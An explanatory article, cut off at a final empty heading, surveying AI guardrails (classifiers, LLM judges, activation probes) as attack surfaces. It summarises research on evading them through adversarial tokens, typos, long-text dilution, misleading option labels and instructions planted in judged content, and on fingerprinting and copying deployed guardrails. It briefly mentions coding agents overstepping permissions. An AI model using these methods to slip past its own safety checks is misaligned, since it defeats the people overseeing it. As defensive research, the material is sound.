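# AI Safety Guardrails and Classifiers as Attack Surfaces

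## What are AI guardrails, and when do they give an attacker something new?

AI guardrails are components that developers add to an AI system to detect, block or refuse harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Most surround a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. LLMs answer questions and write software. When developers give them tools, they can also run commands on a user's behalf and are called agents. A model that helps a chemistry student can also help someone who wants to make a poison, and guardrails are meant to help the system treat the two differently.

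A guardrail is also software that takes in text from strangers and returns a result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) observed in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers' efforts to limit misuse had produced "another surface" for attack, the protections themselves. Some attacks on a protection only defeat it, while others are possible only because it exists.

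*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups guardrails by how they reach a verdict. Rules check fixed features such as keywords or permissions. They are fast and predictable but cannot determine whether a command is safe in its context. A safety classifier is a model that scores text or an action for harm and blocks anything above a threshold. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to read content or a proposed action, write an analysis and return a verdict. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent), groups them by whether they act before, during or after the model's processing.

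### One request through an assistant

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a project that accumulate in a shared code repository. The example comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains how its coding agent screens its own commands. The assistant here is a composite, but most of its parts follow Anthropic's documentation.

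An input classifier reads the request first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds such classifiers. Developers write a constitution, which is a set of rules about a dangerous subject such as biological weapons, generate synthetic conversations from it, and fine-tune a language model on them. Outsiders therefore have little influence over what the classifier learns. The classifier can block the whole request, but the sender learns a good deal from the refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response usually names a policy category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and adds a short explanation. Harmless security work can trigger a "cyber" refusal, and useful biology can trigger a "bio" one. Customers can have a blocked request sent automatically to another Claude model, but the block stays visible because the response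 names the model that answered. Anthropic also charges for some refusals to discourage people from searching for gaps at scale.

Nothing about old branches looks dangerous, so the request reaches the model, which has its own refusal training. According to *ControlNET* (2025), developers train a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on chosen instructions or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this training from guardrails proper because it shapes the model's general behaviour and does not judge each action. The results of the training are stored in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights has those too. The model reads everything in its context, including files and web pages written by strangers, which leaves it open to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in such content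 to redirect the model. Its refusals, written in ordinary prose, also reveal roughly which requests it will refuse.

Some systems check the model from the inside while it works. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues built starts with a linear probe, which reuses the activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway. In its simplest form the probe estimates the probability of harm at each token (a word or piece of a word) as

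σ(Wᵀψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations at that point, W and b are weights that the probe learned in training, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A high score does not refuse anything. It sends the exchange to a second, more expensive check.

The model now lists the remote branches, selects those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. An LLM judge like Anthropic's would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's judge reads little beyond the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve a command, and removes tool results because hostile text can enter through them. Zhou and colleagues report that many other judges read the full context, including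 whatever the agent has fetched from the web. This gives those judges more information, but it also lets anyone who controls a fetched web page put text directly into the guardrail's input.

When the judge denies an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, a human has to decide. The judge relies mainly on a written template with more than twenty default block rules. Users can edit parts of the template, such as the list of trusted servers.

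An output filter reads the assistant's reply as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that classifiers can stop a response partway, and the interface then reports a refusal. By then the sender may already have part of the text and can see where it stopped. A reply in an agreed code can look innocent to a filter that reads only the reply, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which reads each piece of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the separate checks and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. The comparison is weak because the second rate rests on only two findings and the two systems guarded different Claude models, but the lower rate is consistent with the reasoning behind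 the change.

Our annoyed programmer presses the thumbs-down button. The button blocks nothing and tells the user almost nothing, but it adds to the developer's records. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that a click stores the entire conversation for up to five years, and that Anthropic may use feedback to train its models. Safety logs collect material without any click. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products, says the company keeps a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a violation, and the classifier's scores for up to seven. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train its safety team's models on flagged conversations. These logs show outsiders nothing as long as they stay secure, but they can let text from users, including hostile ones, influence later safeguards.

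### Attack surface and security goals

Each of those contacts belongs to the assistant's attack surface. NIST's glossary entry *attack surface* defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. This includes the feedback button, even though it blocks nothing, and the refusal message, because it carries information out.

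Most outsiders have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's weights or code. This can still be enough for evasion, which here means getting harmful content past a guardrail that should have caught it. NIST distinguishes attackers who receive a classifier's numerical score from those who receive only its final label. It reports that recent techniques can evade classifiers in black-box settings with fairly few queries, typically under 1,000. Much of that evidence comes from image classifiers, so the figure may not carry over to language.

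Security engineers sort the damage by three goals, which NIST lists under *security objective*: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US federal standard *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorized disclosure of information, and integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access to a service. NIST's taxonomy for machine learning broadens integrity, so that an attacker violates it by making a system misperform, even without altering anything in it. Under that definition, evading a guardrail and tampering with its training data both violate integrity. An attacker who extracts a guardrail's rules breaches confidentiality, and one who makes it refuse everyone's requests attacks availability.

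### The removal test

Classifying attacks by these goals shows what they damage, but not whether the guardrail created the opening. A better test for that is whether the attacker would still have this option if the developer removed the guardrail and left the rest of the system unchanged.

Evading a guardrail does not by itself count as new exposure, because an attacker who disguises a request to get it past the input classifier could have sent the same request undisguised if there were no classifier. Guardrails do fail fairly often. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrail models, and the best one judged 85.3% of prompts correctly.

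Other attacks are possible only because the guardrail exists. Someone can plant text in a shared document so that a filter refuses every colleague who opens it; without the filter, the document would merely look odd. If a filter blocks any reply that matches a private list, an outsider can work out what is on the list by trying many requests and seeing which replies are blocked. Copying a guardrail newly exposes the guardrail itself, including whatever policy or private data went into it. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports close imitations of the guardrails around three commercial systems, built from their answers alone. The obvious use for a copy is to practise evasion offline, but that gives an attacker nothing new, because without the guardrail there would be nothing to evade.

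The test also depends on what would replace the component. Without the LLM judge, a coding agent might ask the user to approve each command, or it might run everything unchecked. Anthropic accepts that its judge is a large improvement on running unchecked and arguably a step back from careful manual approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the judge stopped 89% of the same set. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own at stake. Still, such a wide gap suggests that human approval often provides little more protection than running unchecked.

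Whether overloading a judge gives an attacker something new depends on a setting the attacker does not control, which determines what happens when the judge reaches no verdict. Zhou and colleagues hid text in content that an agent would fetch, written to resemble the judge's own analysis form, and the judge went on filling in the form at great length. Suppose the developer limits the judge's work, and the judge reaches that limit without a verdict. A fail-open system lets the action through. If the action is harmful, the attacker gains only what they would have had without a judge, so this is a form of evasion. A fail-closed system blocks the action, so the attacker has used a protective component to stop a legitimate user's work. This exposure is only partly new, since an attacker can also try to exhaust the agent's main model directly.

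The test can show that a guardrail gives an attacker something new, but it doesn't measure how large that opening is. A guardrail can add several small openings and still stop far more harm than it lets in, so we need separate evidence to know whether it reduces harm overall.

### Why most blocks can hit harmless requests

Any such balance has to count both kinds of error. A false positive is harmless content that a guardrail blocks, and a false negative is harmful content that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. Because the two rates have different denominators, they produce results that surprise people when harmful requests are rare.

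Take one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier with a 1% false positive rate that catches 95% of harmful requests.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The classifier blocks about 10,000 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones. The chance that a blocked request is harmful is 95 / (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9%. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that only to about 1%, because the false positives would still far outnumber them.

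Lowering the false positive rate helps much more. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that their later system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If we treat those figures as false positive rates and keep the other assumptions, the number of blocks that hit harmless people falls to about 3,800 with the first system and about 500 with the later one. Even with the later system, five in six blocks would hit someone harmless.

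Reducing false positives can make a guardrail miss more of the actions it should catch. Anthropic's judge for coding agents works in two stages, a quick filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real commands from its own staff, Anthropic found that the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

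The 95% catch rate in the example also overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying. If every rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give the attacker a better-than-even chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can suspend an account after repeated blocks. But with 105 harmless blocks for each harmful one, a single block is very weak evidence against the sender. A safety log that kept every blocked conversation would have the same ratio, so anyone who stole it would mostly get the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

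## What weaknesses do guardrail models have of their own?

A catch rate such as the 95% in that example holds only for inputs like those it was measured on. Many guardrails are learned models, usually general-purpose language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers match the labels on a set of examples, but nothing guarantees correct answers on prompts unlike those examples. The resulting errors mostly help attackers evade the guardrail, so by the removal test they weaken the protection and seldom make new attacks possible.

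### Unfamiliar prompts

Young tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from published collections that developers could have used in training. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, and many of them were harmful requests phrased as ordinary professional questions. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall score, 85.3%, but it judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

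The public set also had about 500 harmless prompts, while the new set had only 10, so a guardrail that blocks very little will score much better on the public set even if it generalises perfectly well. Young's totals let us roughly separate this effect from that of novelty. LlamaGuard-3-8B's overall score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its detection of harmful prompts hardly changed. It caught 21 or 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Qwen3Guard did get much worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching about 90% of the public ones but only between 29% and 36% of the new ones. The new set is small, with a margin of error of 8.2 points, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards phrasings that seemed likely to succeed. Qwen3Guard's 33.8% is therefore a poor estimate of its performance on unfamiliar requests in general, but sampling error can't explain a fall of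 more than 50 points.

Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training, but concedes that the data cannot prove it. Test scores can also mislead when a model has not seen the test prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes, the activation-reading classifiers described earlier, on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a probe scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin tested on a dataset left out of training, the figure fell to 91.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the datasets were all malicious or all harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising the source, say from the layout of one company's emails, and learn little about attacks. A second classifier, trained to name the source, was right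 96.6% of the time.

LLM judges are also better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a 2026 comparison. Bad financial advice can look much like good advice, so a judge needs some knowledge of finance to tell them apart.

### Small changes in wording

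*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, EMNLP 2025) tested 15 models on 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. The models missed about 7% of the unsafe prompts on average. Adding a single adversarial token, a word or fragment that an automated search had picked to change the verdict, raised the average to 44.5%, with individual models ranging from 8% to 97%. With four such tokens, every model missed at least 81%.

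The search requires the guardrail's weights, which were public for all 15 models. An attacker facing a hosted guardrail with secret weights would need another method, such as practising on an imitation of it. Bassani and Sanchez also point out that getting past a guardrail does not guarantee a harmful answer, because the assistant behind it may still refuse. The 44.5% is best read as a measure of how easily an attacker who can inspect these models can change their decisions.

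Ordinary spelling mistakes caused errors as well. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guardrail model at the time, missed 1% of the unsafe prompts as written and 20% when the researchers chose the most damaging of five kinds of typo for each prompt. IBM's Granite Guardian models seemed immune to typos in unsafe prompts, but typos in safe prompts caused false positives. One of the models wrongly flagged 3% of the safe prompts without typos and between 40% and 62% with them, depending on the kind of typo. It had apparently learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of danger. A low miss rate on altered prompts means little unless someone has also checked the false positives on safe prompts altered in the same way.

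Even the instructions that developers wrap around a prompt can change a guardrail's result. Young ran five guardrails with seven instruction templates, and the accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard varied by only one point, but it also had the largest drop on new prompts, which casts some doubt on Young's suggestion that such stability may indicate good generalisation.

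### Judges that follow the text they judge

An LLM judge receives its instructions and the material it must assess as one sequence of text, so it may follow a sentence in the material that is addressed to it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this on four judges trained specifically for safety, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. A plain request for a "safe" verdict had almost no effect, with the worst-affected judge missing one more harmful answer than before. The same request did work on a general-purpose judge model, so specialised training seems to make judges less likely to follow direct instructions.

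When the researchers surrounded the 50 harmful answers with harmless, irrelevant text, WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of the four judges, classified all 50 as safe. Changing the style also caused errors, even with no attempt to deceive. When another model retold the answers as stories, the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, or 12 more misses among the 50 harmful answers. A human annotator gave every retold answer the same label as before.

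Two of the guardrails in Young's test sometimes followed the prompt instead of classifying it. Long conversational replies made up 13.6% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's responses and 11.1% of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's, and some contained the harmful material that the guardrail should have blocked. Young counted these replies with an automated detector and checked only a sample by hand. This fault could pass the removal test, because the guardrail adds a second model to the system that will write harmful text. Whether anyone receives that text depends on the surrounding software. A program that extracts the verdict and discards everything else won't expose the text, but it still needs a rule for responses that contain no verdict.

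A guardrail built on the same model as the assistant can share the assistant's flaws. Bassani and Sanchez found that attacks designed for assistants often worked on guardrails derived from similar models.

Unreliable judges also distort research on attacks, because many studies use them to decide whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that the judges' performance fell almost to chance under the conditions typical of such studies. Much of the reported success of some popular attacks came from judges labelling harmless answers as harmful. Published success rates can therefore be too high as well as too low. The studies by Young and by Bassani and Sanchez largely avoid this problem because they compared each guardrail's verdict with a label fixed in advance.

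### Text that the guardrail does not read

A guardrail can judge only the text its surrounding software gives it. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight safety classifier, most guard models have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, a few pages at most. The assistant behind the guardrail may read an entire contract, so if the software shortens the guardrail's copy, the verdict covers only part of what the assistant will act on. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) found a 256-token cut-off in one component of the kNNGuard guardrail. Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate, as when Anthropic withholds tool results from its judge for coding agents.

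Guardrail models can miss unsafe content even when they are given the full text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrail configurations on unsafe passages placed inside harmless Wikipedia text of varying length. The share of unsafe passages they caught was on average 50 percentage points lower in the longest texts than in the shortest, while their accuracy on harmless material hardly changed. Results varied widely between guardrails.

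| Share of unsafe passages caught | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict setting) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

To test whether length alone caused the drop, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with repeated copies of the unsafe passage. The catch rate then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% when the filler was harmless. Most of the loss therefore came from harmless text diluting the unsafe passage. In six of the models, the share of attention on the unsafe passage (how heavily those words weigh in the model's classification) shrank to between a third and a fifth of its original value.

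Ordinary use can cause a milder version of this. Many assistants retrieve documents to help answer a question, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often guardrails changed their verdicts when given those documents too. On average, 10.9% of verdicts on users' requests changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Verdicts on the assistant's replies changed in 8.4% of cases.

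Developers can have the guardrail inspect a long text in pieces. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a classifier that scans overlapping windows and flags the whole input if any window looks unsafe. Chen and colleagues report that a similar method improved the average result of six guardrails by 22% across five benchmarks. Scanning in pieces takes more computation, and every extra window adds another chance of a false positive. If each window had an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, a harmless document of 100 windows would have a 9.5% chance of being blocked. A classifier that sees each window separately also can't detect meaning that depends on passages far apart.

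### Labels on the answers

Some agent systems approve or block actions using a typed decision model, a small model that receives a text and a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option. Each option has a short label and a written definition. The definition is supposed to determine what the option means, and the label only lets the calling program read the answer.

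In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) gave the permissive option a misleading label without changing its definition or the text being judged. On the four models whose input included the label, the share of prohibited actions allowed rose to between 93% and 100%. One of the four, an ordinary language model used as a gate, had been the strictest in the test. It allowed about 5% of prohibited actions with honest labels and all of them with the worst label.

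The other two models were unaffected because their calling library, the code that assembles the model's input, builds that input from the definitions alone. It uses the label only outside the model, to look up the definition and name the answer. The label therefore cannot influence the model's decision, provided that the developer supplies a definition for every option. If a definition is missing, the library uses the label instead. Replacing all labels with neutral letters before each call also works, but it causes some additional false positives. Telling the model to ignore the labels does not work, since the researchers could still find labels that changed its decisions.

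An attacker must first be able to alter the label. Outsiders can't do this when the developer writes the question directly into the program, but some systems assemble the question from a configuration file or from a description that an outside tool supplies.

Even with the fix, attackers can still manipulate a model through the text it judges. For one policy, adding six lines of irrelevant, routine server log raised a model's miss rate from 0% to 63%. Azizi and colleagues also tested the common advice to send uncertain cases to a human. The models' confidence was just as high in the reversed decisions as in the original ones, so reviewing the least certain tenth of cases lowered the miss rate under attack only from 60% to 54%. On the synthetic part of the benchmark, a fixed rule that checked fields such as the destination address made no mistakes. The researchers had built those cases so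 that such a rule was possible, and no comparable rule exists for toxic messages or jailbreaks. Where one does exist, using a learned gate instead adds avoidable weaknesses.

### Separate classifiers and internal activations

Developers can respond to these findings by training a classifier separately from the assistant, on data they control. Anthropic did this with its exchange classifier, which held up far better against paid testers than the public models did in these studies. However, the classifier covers a narrow range of dangers, and the testers did not have its weights, as far as Anthropic's account shows. Separate training alone cannot explain the difference, because developers had trained all ten of Young's guardrails specifically for safety.

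Another defense is to read the assistant's internal activations with a linear probe, which outputs a number and no text, so it cannot start answering the request. The probe also works from the same input as the assistant. At the same false positive rate, Fomin's probes beat two text-only guardrails and an LLM judge on injections hidden in outside content and on attacks against agents. Part of the advantage came from the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the text-only guardrails could not take in.

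These same probes did worse on unfamiliar datasets, and Fomin did not test them against an attacker trying to fool them. Long inputs can defeat activation-based methods too. The part of kNNGuard that reads activations compares each prompt with stored examples, all of them short. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* found that on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, this part ranked unsafe inputs above safe ones only 51% to 60% of the time. Only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents an assistant through an online service has to rely on the provider to add such a probe.

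## Can outsiders identify and copy a deployed guardrail?

Bassani and Sanchez had the weights of every guardrail they attacked. The weights of hosted guardrails are usually private, so an outsider needs a surrogate, which is a model trained to imitate the guardrail. Building and using one takes up to four steps: identify the guardrail, collect its verdicts, train the surrogate on them, and test attacks on the surrogate offline.

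Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the collecting and training steps for language models in general. The attacker sends prompts x to a model M, records the outputs M(x), and trains a surrogate M′ to make the total

Σ L(M′(x), M(x))

as small as possible, where L measures how far the surrogate's output is from the original's on one prompt. For a guardrail, M(x) may be no more than "blocked" or "allowed".

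Each step reduces the work that the attacker later has to do where the operator can see it. An attacker who identifies the guardrail as a public model can download it, which can make collecting verdicts and training a copy unnecessary. Collecting verdicts requires live traffic, but the attacker can choose the most revealing prompts and spread them over many accounts. Training then turns a limited set of recorded verdicts into a model that can judge any number of new prompts at almost no cost. Because the attacker tests these prompts offline, the operator has no blocked requests to log and no account to ban.

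Even a mediocre copy saves a lot of exposure. Suppose that 5% of an attacker's rewordings would get past the real guardrail. Trying them live takes 20 attempts on average, 19 of which the guardrail blocks. Now suppose the attacker has a copy that is right about 90% of the rewordings that would pass and 90% of those that would not, and sends only the ones that the copy lets through. The share of these that really pass is

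(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%,

so about three live attempts are enough, with two blocks. The calculation is somewhat generous to the attacker. Someone who searches hard for prompts that fool the copy will often find mistakes that only the copy makes.

### Identifying the guardrail

A refusal may come from an input filter, an output filter or the assistant's own training, and it is hard to tell which from the refusal alone. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AP-Test, a method for telling these sources apart based on the different mistakes that different guardrail models make.

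The tester needs the weights of each guardrail that might be present. For each candidate, an automated search finds text that makes the candidate wrongly flag a harmless question as unsafe. A separate safety scorer must still rate the same text as safe. Without this second requirement, prompts built to expose LlamaGuard3 also drew refusals 86% of the time from an assistant guarded by WildGuard, presumably because guardrails in general tended to flag the text.

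The tester sends 50 of these prompts to the unknown assistant and counts the refusals. An output filter sees only what the assistant writes, so a second test has the assistant repeat the text. AP-Test then computes a match score,

MS = (min(r, rₜ) / rₜ)^λ,

where r is the share of prompts that the assistant refuses, rₜ is the share that the candidate flags when the tester queries it directly, and λ is a scaling exponent, set to 2 in the experiments. A score of 1 means that the assistant refuses at least as often as the candidate would. The researchers treat any score above 0.5 as a match, which with this exponent means at least 71% of the candidate's own rate. The score takes no account of why the assistant refuses. An assistant that refused everything would score 1 for every candidate, so a careful tester would also send the plain questions as a control.

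The researchers built 11 assistants on each of two language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o: one with no guardrail and ten with different guardrails. AP-Test looked for four open-source guardrails, WildGuard and three generations of LlamaGuard, and was right in every case, for both input and output filters. It was also right about all 36 assistants in a further test that combined different input and output guardrails. It came closest to an error with an assistant that used LlamaGuard3, which scored 0.44 on the output test for LlamaGuard2, meaning it refused about two-thirds as often as LlamaGuard2 would have.

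Two Aegis guardrails, both fine-tuned versions of LlamaGuard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the LlamaGuard input test. A company that privately fine-tunes a public guardrail may therefore be unable to hide which one it started from. A guardrail's owner can use the same kind of test to check whether someone else is running it without permission.

AP-Test got its perfect scores when identifying guardrails from a known set, and it can't recognise one whose weights the tester does not have. Yang, Wu and colleagues left out rule-based filters and call proprietary guardrails a harder, separate problem. Their result matters most for the many smaller services that use a popular public model. LlamaGuard3 had 335,571 downloads in March 2025, although downloads do not show how many services run it.

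### Copying a commercial system

When no public guardrail matches, the attacker has to build a copy from the system's answers. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* describes an attempt on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model. The small model answered a prompt, the commercial system graded the answer, and the grade served as the reward. After each round, the program made new training prompts by varying and combining those on which the copy and the original differed most. The API fees came to less than $85, but the researchers also used a computer with four graphics processors.

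The main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92. To measure it, the researchers gave the copies a multiple-choice test of values, covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics, and scored how well their choices matched those of the commercial systems. A high score shows that copy and original express similar values on these questions, not that the attack recovered 92% of the hidden rules. Two well-behaved chatbots might also agree on most of the questions without any copying, so the rate is hard to interpret without the small model's score before training.

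For a more direct comparison, the researchers had other models rate how harmful the answers to jailbreak prompts were, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

| System | LlamaGuard's rating: original | LlamaGuard's rating: copy | GPT-4o's rating: original | GPT-4o's rating: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |

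LlamaGuard rated the copy of ChatGPT eight times as harmful as the original. On prompt injections, however, GPT-4o rated all three copies slightly safer than the systems they imitated. But a copy that is much easier to jailbreak than the original is a poor guide to which jailbreaks the original would stop.

It is also unclear exactly what the researchers copied. An outsider sees only the combined result of the assistant's refusal training and any separate filters, and the researchers trained the copy on grades from the commercial model itself. The copy is best understood as an imitation of how the whole system treats harmful requests. It does not show how many filters there are, where they sit or what thresholds they use. The researchers also did not test attacks developed on the copy against the commercial systems, which would have been the most relevant test for an attacker.

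### Surrogates taken from a model's own weights

Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Targeting Alignment*, using models whose weights they had. They start from the idea that refusal training creates a kind of safety classifier inside a model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they found that the internal representations of refused and accepted prompts were furthest apart somewhere before the last layer. If the decision is largely complete by then, an attacker can predict it without the later layers.

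In one study, each surrogate consisted of a model's first layers and a small classifier trained on top to predict whether the full model would refuse. Across five models, the best surrogates reached F1 scores above 80% with as little as a fifth of the original layers. (F1 combines the share of refusals that a surrogate catches with the share of its predicted refusals that are correct.) Attacks developed on a surrogate built from half of Llama 2 succeeded against the full model 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks developed on the full model.

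So a partial copy can be a better practice target than the original, at least for this model. This is probably because the surrogate has one output, refuse or comply, which the search can optimize directly. However, the method needs the weights, so it doesn't help against a hosted model. It matters mainly to companies that build a product on an open-weight model and rely on that model's own refusals for protection.

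### What antivirus verdicts reveal

Antivirus software offers a longer record of what people can learn from verdicts alone. Much of it relies on signatures, patterns that identify known malicious programs. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) describes the most common kind as one or more fixed sequences of bytes, sometimes with gaps between them. Commercial vendors keep their signatures secret, and a scanner may return only "malicious" or "benign".

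Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a scanner's verdict reveals in *Breaking the Black Box*. Their system, AVHunter, blanks out part of a detected file and checks whether the scanner still flags it. It repeatedly halves the search region until it finds a single byte on which the verdict depends, then masks that byte and looks for the next. A one-megabyte file has about 2²⁰ bytes, so 20 halvings should be enough to find one such byte, and the measured average was 19.2 queries. Searching a whole file took 67 queries on average and less than two seconds.

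The researchers tested AVHunter on ClamAV, whose signatures are public. They could locate the matching signature in 96.64% of the samples, and in 97.39% of those, the bytes AVHunter had found overlapped with it. Overlap falls short of recovering the full rule, but it shows that yes-or-no answers are enough to locate the evidence behind a decision. The researchers had no public signatures to compare against for ten commercial products, so they used indirect checks. Changing the located regions hid malware from the scanners 84% of the time on average, and copying those regions into harmless programs caused false alarms in nine of the 11 products.

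AVHunter also trained a surrogate of each product, and the surrogates agreed with the real products on 97.4% of files. Earlier methods that recorded a verdict for each file, without probing inside it, reached about 94.5%. Overall agreement turned out to be a bad measure of how useful a copy is. When two existing evasion methods had access only to the surrogates' verdicts, the files they produced got past the real products just 9% and 21% of the time. The 84% depended on knowing which bytes mattered. This is another reason for caution about the 0.92 in the chatbot study, since a copy can agree with the original on nearly everything and still be of little help in finding inputs that get past the original.

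The parallel between scanners and guardrails has limits. In 93% of the samples, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes. A language model may base its verdict on a whole paragraph, so repeatedly halving a prompt may not isolate a single decisive word. The researchers also ran the scanners on their own computer, where they could make unlimited queries unobserved. The operator of a hosted guardrail can limit and monitor queries, but a guardrail that ships with downloadable software lacks this protection. Public moderation endpoints fall somewhere in between.

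### Does secrecy help?

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Uber of which facts about a guardrail are worth hiding. The guardrail checks each message to and from a company's AI agent against lists of what that agent is for. An AI travel agent, for instance, may book hotels but not give medical advice. The guardrail is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model that reads the lists and returns a single word, allow or block.

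The engineers had six language models attack the system over several turns. They gave some attackers only the general design. They gave others the exact model and the structure of its prompt, and the best informed got the list of allowed purposes word for word. Being told the exact model did not further help attackers that had already been told there was a guardrail. The list helped most, but the system still blocked over 85% of the attacks from the most capable attacker, compared with at least 90% in all other conditions.

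This result does not necessarily contradict Bassani and Sanchez's finding that access to the model was decisive. The attackers at Uber knew the model's name but, as far as the description shows, only wrote and revised prompts. An attacker could download Qwen3-30B-A3B and search its weights as Bassani and Sanchez did, so the test shows only that knowing the name helps little if the attacker doesn't then use the model. The block rates are also uncertain, because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, and Pal and colleagues do not explain whether they counted those refusals as successful blocks.

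An attacker who has the list of allowed purposes can see how to present a forbidden request as a permitted one. The list also makes the guardrail effective. On the team's benchmark, the guardrail caught 57.3% of out-of-scope requests with a general description of the agent and 93.5% with a refined list, so Uber can't drop it. The company would also struggle to keep the list entirely secret, because anyone who uses a travel agent can guess most of its allowed purposes and learn more from what it refuses. Uber published its method, its choice of model and the lists for its benchmark, but withheld its exact production prompt. That may be a sensible division, because a guardrail's accuracy can depend on its instruction template, as Young found. An attacker who practises on the right model with the wrong prompt may therefore get misleading results.

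Openness has benefits that this kind of test does not measure. Nearly everything in the previous section about typos, long texts and misleading labels came from outsiders who could run the guardrails themselves. Public models also protect developers who could never train their own. But an attacker who identifies a public guardrail can practise on it without collecting data or training a copy, and its owner can't tell who is doing so. Secrecy does not prevent copying, as the antivirus results show, but it forces the attacker to send queries, which the operator can count, limit and study. For a guardrail that protects against very serious harm, keeping the weights private seems worth the loss of outside scrutiny if the operator pays independent testers to replace some of it.

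### Making copying harder

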